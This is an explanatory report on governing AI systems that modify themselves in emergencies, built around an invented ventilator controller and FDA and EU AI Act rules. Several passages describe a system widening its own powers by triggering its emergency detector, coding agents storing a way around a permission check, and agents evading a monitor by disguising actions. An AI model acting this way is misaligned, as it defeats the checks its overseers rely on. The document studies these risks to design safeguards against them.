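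The nuclear test is also much weaker when software applies it. A senior operator looking for a permitted alternative can telephone a colleague, call in another shift or think of something that no procedure mentions. The hypothetical controller can consider only the options its developers gave it, and it can't find out whether a neighbouring hospital has spare staff, so a permitted alternative would almost never be apparent to it. A person therefore has to apply that part of the test.

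Regulators have kept this decision with people even in highly automated operations. For drones, the eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the authority to deviate to the remote pilot in command. The NRC's rules for new kinds of reactor, in the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, require a licensed person to approve an emergency departure from the licence. When the plant is adjusting its output to match demand, the same section lets an automated system refuse, on its own, a demand that could threaten safe operation. Software can keep the plant inside its approved limits without human approval, but a person must approve going outside them. A similar rule for hospitals would let a ventilator controller stop itself at any time, but not approve changes to itself.

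### Letting the system detect the emergency

The argument for automatic detection is strongest where people are too slow. Nobody could have approved each adjustment that the X-15's controller or the F-15's networks made in flight, so requiring approval for each one would have ruled out adaptation. Software can also monitor ten hospitals at once and may detect a pattern that no single physician could see.

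Some systems, such as spacecraft and undersea vehicles, can lose contact with their operators. If only a person may declare an emergency, a system that nobody can reach is barred from modifying itself just when doing so might be most useful. A hospital that loses its network connection, by contrast, still has physicians on site. Under the nuclear reporting rules, a plant whose notification system fails has to telephone or use any other method that gets the report through as soon as practical. A hospital permission can likewise give the declarer a deputy and a second telephone line instead of transferring the power to the software.

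The main argument against letting a detector declare an emergency is that false alarms could outnumber real emergencies, which are rare. If the detector gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and a real emergency comes once in ten years, there would be three or four false alarms for every real emergency. Each false alarm would let the system change a model that was working properly. A single fault can also upset several systems at once, as the electrical fault on the X-15 did, so a fault that cuts the link to the operators could also corrupt the readings that the detector uses. An attacker who can feed in false data could trigger the declaration and then supply bad cases for retraining.

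Automatic detection also gives a system a way to widen its own powers. If a declared emergency allows the controller to make changes that raise its score, and its settings influence the detector's readings, then training can favour settings that set off the detector. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as no one intended the coding agents described earlier to store a way around a permission check. If the detector's threshold is adjustable, the system can lower it. The threshold and the detector's data therefore belong among the protected parts, which the next section covers.

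In the ventilator example, speed has only a small benefit. If the unchanged controller is still running, each hour of waiting for a signature leads to about 1.5 more unsafe settings than a good change would have produced. If clinicians have already taken over, the difference is 0.6. A bad change could do much more harm than this, so it is worth waiting an hour for someone to read the evidence. The controller can watch for an emergency and alert staff, but a person should declare it.

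That answer won't work for a vehicle out of contact or an aircraft with only seconds to respond. In those cases, people can decide before departure by specifying the conditions, the permitted adjustments and the time limit. They can also let automatic detection trigger only changes as narrow as the X-15's single gain for each axis, though the X-15 crash shows that even such a narrow permission can be dangerous.

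### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

There is much more evidence about emergency declarations by governments than by AI systems. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied whether constitutional emergency powers help countries save lives in natural disasters, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. One index measured how easily a government could declare an emergency. Another measured the powers it would gain, such as suspending rights, dissolving parliament, seizing property and censoring the press. They compared disaster deaths, controlling for the number of people affected, national income, population, form of government and other differences.

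Countries whose constitutions granted more emergency powers had more deaths. In the main estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index of powers goes with about 16% more deaths in a year. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect in the main analysis, although countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for declaring one also tended to have more deaths.

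Bjørnskov and Voigt consider it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power, but their results leave room for doubt. The link between emergency powers and deaths was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If extra powers cost lives because governments misuse them, one would expect the link to appear mainly after a declaration. However, they estimated that comparison imprecisely, so it can't settle the matter. Countries with stronger emergency clauses may also differ in ways the study didn't measure, such as how well their civil services work.

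This is weak evidence about a ventilator controller, because a model has no political career to protect and would not be given the power to censor the press. But the provider and the hospitals do have interests of their own. The finding gives some reason to worry more about what a declaration allows than about how hard it is to make, and so to put more effort into limiting the changes than into requiring extra signatures.

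Requiring more signatures may even make unlawful declarations more likely. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps governments in a hurry ignore a demanding procedure, or a longer procedure gives them more steps to get wrong. Either could happen in a hospital, where somebody who needs five signatures at three in the morning may make the change first and collect the signatures later.

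There are still reasons to put the trigger in writing. Voigt reports that countries without emergency clauses are significantly more likely to declare emergencies than similar countries that have them. Voigt argues for such clauses because rules written in calm conditions can restrain people who would otherwise overreact to a rare threat. Hospital managers will feel the same pressure to do something in the first week of an outbreak.

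### A trigger for the ventilator controller

For the hypothetical ten-hospital group, the trigger might read as follows. All of its figures are invented.

1. Clinicians review the controller's settings for patients with the suspected new disease and record unsafe ones in a log that the controller cannot alter. If they find at least 10 unsafe settings in a batch of 200, clinicians take over those patients' ventilators wherever the hospital has enough staff. This step needs no declaration.
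2. After such a batch, the group's medical director, or a deputy named in advance, may declare an emergency. The director must first find that at least one hospital has fewer clinicians than its plan for manual ventilation requires, that no tested mode suits the disease, and that the provider cannot deliver a tested update within 72 hours.
3. The head of clinical engineering confirms that the safety monitor, the logs and the fallback are working in every hospital that the declaration covers. Without this confirmation the declaration has no effect there.
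4. The declaration expires after 72 hours, or earlier if a tested update arrives or the hospitals find enough clinicians.
5. The regional health authority may renew it once, for another 72 hours. Any further renewal also needs the regulator's consent. Nobody employed by the provider may declare or renew.
6. The controller may alert staff to a possible emergency. It may not declare or renew one, or change any number in this text.

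The threshold of 10 unsafe settings in 200 is 5%, which is the clinicians' own unsafe rate for the new disease. Reaching it is therefore a reason to stop using the controller before anyone considers changing it. A batch would reach the threshold less than 1% of the time if the controller were working normally, with 2% of its settings unsafe, and about 96% of the time at the outbreak's rate of 8%.

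Counting only patients with the suspected disease sets off the trigger much sooner. If a tenth of ventilated patients have it, they account for about 71 settings a day across the group, so a batch takes about three days to collect. If the 5% threshold applied to all patients, the overall rate would not reach it until half of them had the new disease.

The declaration is split between two people, following a rule on worker fatigue at nuclear plants (reproduced by FindLaw). Under that rule, before a plant waives its limits on working hours, a manager must find the waiver necessary, and a supervisor must assess face to face whether the worker can work safely. Here, the medical director judges whether the hospitals need the change, and the engineer judges whether the system is fit for it.

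A declaration permits changes in general, but someone must still approve each one. The hospitals can collect cases and retrain a copy before anyone declares an emergency, so 72 hours is less tight than it sounds. Later sections cover the approval of each change and what happens to a changed model when the declaration expires.

### Too loose and too tight

Suppose the drafters had chosen a looser trigger, in which four unsafe settings in one hospital on one day start a 72-hour emergency across the group. Although this threshold looks about as strict as the one above, since four out of 71 is more than 5%, a hospital would reach it by chance on about 5% of days even when the controller is working normally. With ten hospitals, there would be a false alarm roughly every other day. The group would spend about 80% of its time in a declared emergency even with no cases of the new disease, and staff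 would soon stop taking declarations seriously.

When a trigger is too strict, its failure is harder to notice. Suppose the rule required at least 8% of all settings to be unsafe on three days in a row. Even if every patient had the new disease and the controller's true rate of unsafe settings was exactly 8%, the daily figure would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. The hospitals would wait about two weeks, on average, for three days in a row that met the threshold. If they left the unchanged controller running until then, it would make about 800 unsafe settings, compared with 500 if clinicians had taken over at once.

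The draft trigger has a similar weakness because it depends on clinicians reviewing settings, and in a severe outbreak they may be too busy to complete a batch. The log would then contain few unsafe settings because nobody was looking for them. The group could have the medical director notified whenever reviews fall behind, so that missing reviews are not mistaken for evidence that the settings are safe.

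The group can easily check whether a trigger is too loose by applying it to a few years of ordinary records and counting the emergencies it would have allowed. To check whether it is too tight, staff would have to simulate outbreaks that begin slowly, affect some hospitals before others and leave some records missing.

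## Limiting what the system may change

Declaring an emergency allows a system to change itself, and the change limits fix which parts it may alter and by how much. They need to be exact enough for software to enforce, because nobody will have time during an outbreak to argue over whether a retrained module counts as a minor adjustment. Without these limits, a neural-network controller could alter its alarms, its records and the program that tests it, far more than the single gain the X-15 adjusted for each axis. FDA's device rules and the EU Machinery Regulation add further limits, which the next section covers.

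### What to limit

Change limits must specify which components the system may change, how much and how often it may change them, how many sites may receive a change at once, and which data the system may learn from. They must also cap the total drift from the approved version.

An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that freezing part of a model can help it learn a new task when engineers must also guarantee its performance on an old one. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) trained a network on one task and then on a second, while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the first. With no weights frozen, the network reached about 20% accuracy on the second task. When they used a sample of the second task's data to choose 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy averaged 73%, probably because the guarantee had fewer moving weights to cover.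 When they chose the weights without that sample, the best average was 39%. A provider that has even a few cases resembling the emergency may therefore be able to write a more useful limit that lets fewer weights change.

The system should not change its model faster than staff can judge each change. At each hospital in the invented ventilator group, a bad version would make about 14 unsafe settings a day and a good version about two, so a day is usually long enough to tell them apart. If the controller changed again within that day, staff would not know which version had caused the unsafe settings.

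Starting the change at one hospital keeps a possible bad version out of the other nine and adds only about two unsafe settings on the first day, if clinicians run the ventilators at those nine. The clinicians would make about 32 unsafe settings that day, while a changed controller with a 10% chance of being bad would make about 30 on average. Waiting does more harm where a hospital has too few clinicians and must keep using the unchanged controller, so the change should probably start there. But a short-staffed hospital is also the least able to review the new settings, and another hospital may have to lend it a reviewer.

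The limit on data matters because a system that learns from its own output can reinforce its own mistakes. If the controller treats every setting that no clinician corrected as a good one, it will learn from settings nobody had time to check. Gong and colleagues recommend checking the origin of training material before it can influence an update, in a way the system cannot override. The hospitals could allow the controller to learn only from cases that a clinician has reviewed. Even then, cases from the first week will understate lung injuries, because some take days to appear. The controller therefore also needs a fixed limit on air pressure.

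### How small steps add up

A test on a finite number of patients can't show that two versions are exactly equal, so such tests often accept a new version that might be slightly worse. One such step may do little harm, but the harm can add up over repeated steps. If the hospitals allowed each version an unsafe rate one percentage point above the last, five steps could take a good version from 3% to 8%, the rate of the unchanged controller.

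Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The approval rule allowed a new version to lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it improved on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from version to version. Every proposal met the rule, but each pair of them lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty would lower both by 12.5 points.

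Whether the software declined depended on which earlier versions the test compared each new version with. When Feng and colleagues compared it only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they had started. Comparing it with every earlier approved version controlled the decline. When they compared it only with the original, software that had become much better than the original could lose most of that gain and still pass. This happened in simulations where the proposed changes improved the software for a while and then alternately worsened and recovered.

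The strictest comparison was slower to approve large improvements. It also failed in simulations where shifting conditions kept changing which version was better, because a bad version could look good when it was tested. An outbreak may well create such conditions. A fixed cap on drift is cruder, but it doesn't require guessing how the patients will change.

Changes that are safe separately but dangerous together can still fall within a cap on drift. Gong and colleagues list this problem as unsolved. Suppose one change makes the invented controller respond more strongly to low blood oxygen, and another averages the oxygen reading over a longer period to remove noise. Each could pass its own test, but together they would make the controller react strongly to old readings, so it could overshoot in both directions. Testers therefore have to examine the whole updated controller as well as the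 latest change.

### Parts the system may never alter

Some parts have to stay out of the system's reach however small the proposed change.

| Protected part | Reason for protecting it |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system could score better by pursuing something easier, such as high blood oxygen at any air pressure |
| Hard safety bounds | Training on averages can trade a rare fatal injury for many small improvements |
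| Monitor | A weaker monitor could miss every later fault |
| Logs | Staff need a true record to find a fault and undo it |
| Acceptance test | An easier test would let a worse version pass |
| Fallback | If a bad change also damages the fallback, staff have nothing safe to switch to |
| Change limits | A system that can widen its own limits can reach every other part in this table |

The emergency trigger belongs with them, as the previous section explained.

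A change can also make a protected part fail without altering it. If the monitor relies on the controller's estimate of lung stiffness and retraining makes that estimate wrong, the monitor will use the wrong value too. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor readings.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such protection in robots that keep learning. Before a robot enters service, its operator freezes a written list that includes the robot's purpose, prohibitions and authority, the holders of its update keys, and the rules for auditing it. Software computes a hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The robot may learn anything that stays within the list. Only the operator's signature can widen the list, and each such change produces a new public hash. Qin and colleagues warn that people who have to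 sign too often will stop reading what they sign.

Putting the limits into a model's instructions does not reliably enforce them. When Qin and colleagues taught prohibitions to three small language models, the models mostly became more cautious in general, and a scrambled version of the rule often worked about as well. Two leading commercial models behaved well on the same tests with or without the rule, so their good behaviour came from their makers' training, not the operator's instruction.

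The frozen list can be wrong. If patients with the new disease need more air pressure than the hard bound allows, clinicians can set the ventilator by hand while the provider revises the bound through its ordinary process.

### Four controls and their evidence

Gong and colleagues' September 2026 survey describes four controls on self-modification. One is modification boundaries, which restrict what the system may change and who may widen that range. A coding agent, for example, might be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit its security tests or give itself new permissions. The best direct evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who ran 32 disguised attempts to get around a software boundary. A monitor that checked only the name of each action let through 75% of them, because an agent forbidden to delete a log, for instance, can overwrite it with an empty file. Two intermediate designs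 let through 50% and 25%. A monitor that traced what each action read or altered stopped all 32. Qin and colleagues ran the attacks in their own software testbed and acknowledge that nobody can build a reliable monitor of this kind for unrestricted actions. The task is easier for a ventilator controller, which needs only a short list of actions.

The second control is to test a candidate before adopting it, either on a separate copy or in "shadow" mode, where it receives live readings but controls nothing. Feng and colleagues' simulations support this, but only if the test uses the right comparison.

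Independent authorisation means that whatever proposes a change cannot approve it. There is little direct evidence on how many bad changes a separate approver would catch. Gong and colleagues note that a second evaluator may share the first one's blind spots; for example, two models trained on the same data might. They want any change to the tests or the update process to need approval from an authority that the change cannot replace.

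The last control is to keep traceable versions and a way to recover. For each accepted change, Gong and colleagues would record its source, its test results, its approver and everything that later depended on it. Testing can't replace these records. Qin and colleagues gave 24 questions to two commercial models from different companies and got identical results, so their test would not have shown if one had been swapped for the other.

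An experiment in Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026) shows why recovery has to cover more than the part that changed first. Tallam changed a language-model agent's written description of itself from careful to decisive, let it store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description. A second model scored how decisively the agent handled five risky tasks, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the changes and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. Because the experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, it shows that the effect can happen but not how large it usually is.

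Restoring software doesn't undo physical harm either. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where replacing the controller cannot by itself stop a blackout that is already spreading. The hypothetical hospitals would likewise have to examine every patient a bad version had treated.

### Limits on weights and limits on outputs

Software can enforce limits on a model's weights exactly by checking them after each training step and moving any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range. It is harder to choose ranges that keep the model's behaviour safe.

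Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose the allowed range for each weight by calculating the worst result that any combination of weights within the ranges could produce. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 10, it contributes between 9 and 11 to the output. The method calculates such intervals layer by layer through the network, while an optimiser looks for the widest ranges that still meet the safety requirement. Any update within those ranges also meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it. If the requirement is based on a sample of cases, the guarantee holds only with a calculated probability.

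*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to software that chooses actions. It lists every situation in which some action is dangerous, and requires the network to give the safe actions a combined probability above a set threshold. With three safe actions, the threshold is three-quarters, so at least one safe action has a probability of more than a quarter and any dangerous action has less than a quarter. Since the software always picks the most probable action, it picks a safe one.

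They tested the method on a small grid game in which a character must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. They trained networks on one layout, retrained them on another, and then tested them on the first again. Over ten training runs, 10% of crossings of the first layout were safe after unrestricted retraining. The figure was 60% with a softer method, which penalises changes to important weights but does not forbid them, and 100% with fixed ranges. The networks mastered the second layout under all three methods.

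Fixed ranges protect only what the system could already do safely. In the invented hospitals, they could stop the controller from mistreating ordinary patients after retraining, but would not guarantee safe treatment of the new disease. Anisimov and colleagues could list every dangerous square on a small lake, but nobody can list every dangerous state of a patient. In deep networks, the calculated intervals widen with each layer until the early layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoided this in their language-model tests by retraining only one final layer, which resembles the invented controller's small retrainable part.

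Without such a calculation, a cap on how far weights move is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of two chosen weights in an image classifier and cut its accuracy by 99.8%, while reversing 100,000 random ones often had little effect. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also cautions that penalising changes to sensitive weights does not necessarily preserve a model's overall behaviour.

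Changes in a model's output may be a better warning sign of forgetting than changes in its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared a model's probabilities for its possible answers before and after retraining. The size of the shift in these probabilities on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models, while the size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found only a moderate link between shift and forgetting on one dataset, and on a biomedical dataset a larger shift often went with less forgetting. Each of those two comparisons used only six models, so the question remains open.

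An output limit can apply directly to what reaches the patient. A separate device that caps air pressure at a fixed maximum works no matter how the model's weights have changed. But Anisimov and colleagues point out that such a device can hide the fact that a system no longer behaves safely. If the controller keeps outputting dangerously high pressures and the device keeps reducing them to the maximum, the readings stay within bounds while patients get the wrong treatment for days. The device should count its interventions, and staff should stop the controller if the count rises.

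Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, place a more flexible check outside the learning system. One component proposes an action, a second scores its safety, and a third allows or blocks it. The third also blocks a proposal when the score is uncertain or people have audited too few similar cases. Engineers can correct the safety check with a small signed update, without changing the controller. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the design in software but say they cannot yet show evidence for all its uses. With a new disease, such a check would probably block many proposals at first, leaving those decisions to clinicians.

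For a ventilator, output limits should be the main safeguard because it has only a few outputs and physicians already know the safe range for each. Weight limits are still useful because they reduce how much of the model testers have to examine.

### Changes outside the model

A rule that limits changes to "the model" leaves much of the system free to change. Big Sleep, described earlier, gained its abilities from added tools. Goemans and colleagues point out that access to restricted data, or more computing time for each answer, can also give an unchanged model new abilities. They cite a small model that matched larger ones by generating and combining many attempts.

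A system's memory can weaken a limit even when nobody edits the limit. Qin and colleagues imagine a robot that learns that one glass shelf bends and that it should grip lower there. This lesson is harmless until the robot generalises it into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain. A reviewer can read a stored memory but can't easily predict how much it will affect later decisions, which is why Tallam considers memory much harder to govern than written instructions.

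The hypothetical ventilator controller has alarm delays, sensor filters and a list of the patients it treats, but no written memories. If the limits named only its weights, it could lengthen an alarm delay and still comply. The safest way to draft the limits is to forbid any change they do not expressly permit.

### Limits for the ventilator controller

The table applies only during a declared emergency. All its figures are invented. Pressures are in centimetres of water, the usual unit for ventilators.

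| Subject | Permitted | Permitted with approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain the small module on a spare computer | Put the retrained module into service, at most once in 24 hours | Change the main weights |
| Pressure, compared with the approved version | Any difference, in a copy that treats nobody | Ordinary patients: up to 1. New disease: up to 2 per change and 5 in total | Any larger difference, or any pressure above 30 |
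| Sites | Run a copy in shadow mode at all ten hospitals | Start at one hospital, then extend after 24 hours | Start at several hospitals at once |
| Data | Use cases that clinicians in the group have reviewed | Add reviewed cases from other hospitals | Learn from unreviewed settings |
| Alarms and sensors | Alert staff, or stop the controller | Make an alarm sound earlier | Delay an alarm or change a sensor filter |
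| Protected parts | Read them | None | Any change |

The pressure caps differ because the approved version is a good standard for ordinary patients but a poor one for patients with the new disease. A single tight cap would keep the controller close to the settings that are causing the problem. For patients with the new disease, the cap on total change matters more than the cap on each change, because a declaration and one renewal last six days, and daily changes of 2 could otherwise add up to 12.

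A program outside the controller can check whether the retrained version stays within the caps by running it and the approved version on the same stored cases and comparing the settings they produce. It should use the largest difference, not the average, because an average could hide a large change for patients with asthma. The stored cases need to include enough of those patients to reveal such a change.

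Clinicians have to decide which patients have the new disease. If the controller decided, it could misclassify ordinary patients and apply the looser cap to them, and its settings would still appear to comply.

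## Getting the changes approved by a regulator

A provider and a hospital can agree on limits to changes, but the regulator approved one particular controller, and a retrained version may legally count as a different product. The provider can ask the regulator to approve a set of changes before anyone needs them, or ask during the emergency for permission to use a version that has not been through the normal assessment. Both routes exist in some form in the United States and the European Union. However, legislators wrote the emergency exceptions mainly for new products, and they don't suit a product that changes while in use.

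### The US plan for later changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a company submits to the FDA along with a medical device, lists changes the company may make later. Once the plan is approved, the company can make changes consistent with it without the new application they would normally need. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements for each change and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

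The FDA describes its expectations for these plans in the guidance introduced in the first section. The FDA Group (2025) reports in *RA/QA News Roll* that the August 2025 version dropped references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The plan still has three parts, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance still explains when a change needs a new application. The detailed advice and examples that follow come from the 2024 text and are recommendations, whereas section 515C is binding.

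The "description of modifications" lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should reach afterwards. The FDA advises companies to include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. For the invented ventilator controller, "retrain the small module for patients with low blood oxygen and elastic lungs, to bring unsafe settings down to 3%" might be specific enough, but "adapt to new diseases" would not be.

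The "modification protocol" explains how the company will make and check each change. It covers data handling, retraining, performance tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and how updates reach users. The FDA's suggested questions for companies include how they will notice worse performance in a subgroup of patients and whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The "impact assessment" weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It should also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Gong and colleagues list that problem as unsolved, so a provider planning several changes may struggle to write this part honestly.

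A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so nobody can widen it in the middle of an outbreak. One of the application types the FDA considers suitable for revising a plan is the "180-Day" supplement, whose name gives a rough idea of how long a revision takes.

The FDA is open to changes that software installs automatically, but regards them as more complex. It suggests "boundaries or guardrails" for such changes, which for the ventilator controller would be the caps on pressure, frequency and sites in the previous section. The agency also urges companies that make life-supporting devices to discuss a plan with its reviewers before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes such a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous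 learning".

Section 515C doesn't mention emergencies. A change that the plan covers is lawful at any time, so a 72-hour declaration would be an extra restriction that the provider wrote into its own plan. The plan also belongs to the provider. If the provider never applied for one, ten hospitals could properly declare an emergency and still have no approved change to make.

### The FDA's ventilator example

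The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical product much like the invented controller. The product's software recommends ventilator settings, and a clinician enters them into the machine. The company has an approved plan to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously lacked data, and to adapt the model to individual sites. The aim is to reduce variation in the volume of each breath and the volume of air per minute.

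In one scenario, the company retrains the model on new patients and checks it against their outcomes and any injuries, using criteria from its protocol. It then updates the labelling and installs the new version only at the sites concerned, without submitting a new application. In the other, the company makes the same change but has to use a different reference standard (the agreed way of deciding what the right answer was) from the one in its protocol. It then needs a new application, even though the plan lists the change.

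An outbreak would probably resemble the scenario with the different standard. Physicians have not yet agreed on the right settings for a new disease, so the standard in the plan may be the first thing to fail. The FDA's example is also easier than the invented one because a clinician enters every setting and might catch a bad recommendation.

Another FDA example is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The company plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. Simulations by Feng and colleagues showed that when updates are compared only with the original, the software can lose most of its later improvements.

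In a second scenario for the same product, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. Even though this is a benefit, the company needs a new application before it can market the device for predicting instability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

### When the provider cannot follow the plan

The FDA calls it a "deviation" when a company does not or cannot follow its plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application before the company makes it. A deviation would generally make the device illegal to ship, and the agency can seize devices or seek a court order.

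A provider that decides not to use its plan has not deviated from it. If the retrained controller fails its test, the provider can lawfully leave the approved version in place and let clinicians take over, but it breaks the law if it installs the failed version. An emergency plan should state this explicitly, because the pressure to install something will be greatest when the test results are disappointing.

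The FDA aims to decide most applications under its 510(k) route, which covers devices similar to one already on sale, within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. In the invented example, if clinicians ran the ventilators during a 90-day wait at the height of the outbreak, there would be about 1,300 more unsafe settings than with an approved plan that worked at once. The FDA relaxed its rules on ventilator changes during COVID-19, as a later section explains, but no provider can rely on that in advance.

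### Few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) measures how often companies have used this route. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents included a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Some of the missing parts may exist, since companies may withhold trade secrets from these documents.

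Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unknown. The number may be low partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Some devices may also not need a plan. A hospital that wants an emergency permission will probably find that its device has no approved changes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Its maker updated the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Checking against both the original targets and the previous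 version guards against more kinds of decline than either check would alone. But the maker was updating a locked diagnostic model at its own pace, so the update is evidence that the legal mechanism works and provides little evidence about using it within hours.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

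Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements. This description is similar to a PCCP, but there is much less official advice on how to write it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider can't tell whether an assessor would accept "retraining within these pressure limits" or would want each possible result described.

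Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. A limited search found none published as of early December 2026. Until the Commission issues them, the safest course is to write the description as if for the FDA, with numbers and tests.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those that help dispatch ambulances, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Articles 43 and 46 were not postponed, but they have little to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect.

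If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the same regulation exempts that model from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Suppose the invented controller goes on sale in 2027 and retrains itself during an outbreak in 2029. If the retraining counts as a significant design change, the provider must meet every high-risk requirement, including conformity assessment, while the outbreak is still under way. The regulation doesn't specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a design change, so a provider would do well to ask its assessor before 2028.

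### Urgent use before authorisation

Article 46 of the Act is an emergency exception that lets a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, authorise a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The applicant must justify the request with exceptional reasons concerning public security, human life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation is valid only in that country and for a limited period, while the assessment goes ahead without undue delay.

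Article 46 postpones the procedure, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and if the Commission finds an authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

In some urgent cases, including a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system and request authorisation during or after its use. The provision does not mention hospitals. If the regulator refuses authorisation, whoever is using the system must stop at once and discard all the results and outputs. This is easy with a flood forecast that nobody has acted on, but it does little good if a dispatch system has already sent the only free ambulance to the wrong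 street.

It is unclear whether Article 46 covers a system that changes itself when already in service. The article applies to placing a system on the market and "putting into service", which the Act defines as supplying a system for its first use. On a literal reading, a dispatch system that retrains itself after two years of use is not being supplied for first use. But recital 128 of the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one, and Article 46 is an exception to all of Article 43, including the duty to reassess a system after a substantial modification.

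The broader reading is more persuasive. Under the narrower reading, an authority could approve an unfamiliar system in a crisis but not a corrected version of one that staff already knew. Even so, the broader reading would help only with versions that already exist, because an authority can't conclude that a version meets the requirements before the system has produced it. An authority could therefore at most use Article 46 to approve changed versions one at a time.

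### Why medical devices have their own exception

The last paragraph of Article 46 excludes AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, and leaves those products to the emergency exceptions in those laws. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list. The Commission proposed moving the regulation to Section B, where most of the Act would no longer apply directly. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parliament and the member states declined to do so in the Digital Omnibus. The European Union instead told the Commission to decide by August 2027 which of the Act's overlapping requirements it can limit. The Commission may not limit Article 43, so the rule on substantial modification will stay.

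A ventilator controller therefore needs permission under Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation. If someone makes a justified request, a national authority may allow a specific device that has not been through its conformity assessment, provided that using it is in the interest of public health or patient safety. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states unless the permission is for a single patient. In exceptional cases the Commission may extend the permission to the whole EU for a limited time.

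Article 59 is looser than Article 46 in that it doesn't expressly require the authority to find that the device meets every requirement, but it is stricter in that it doesn't let a hospital start using the device and seek approval afterwards. The ten invented hospitals would have to submit the retrained controller and wait for an answer. If the answer took a day, clinicians would make about 14 more unsafe settings than a good version of the controller would have made, which is a modest harm to accept for an independent review. If it took three weeks, they would make 300 more. Before an emergency, a hospital group can ask the authority what evidence it would need and how fast it could reply.

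EU device law has no settled equivalent of a PCCP. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's concept of a substantial modification has no match in the Medical Device Regulation, so a provider may have to judge the same update by two different tests. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would add PCCPs to device law. Legislators were still working on it in August 2026, when the account by Freyer and colleagues ends.

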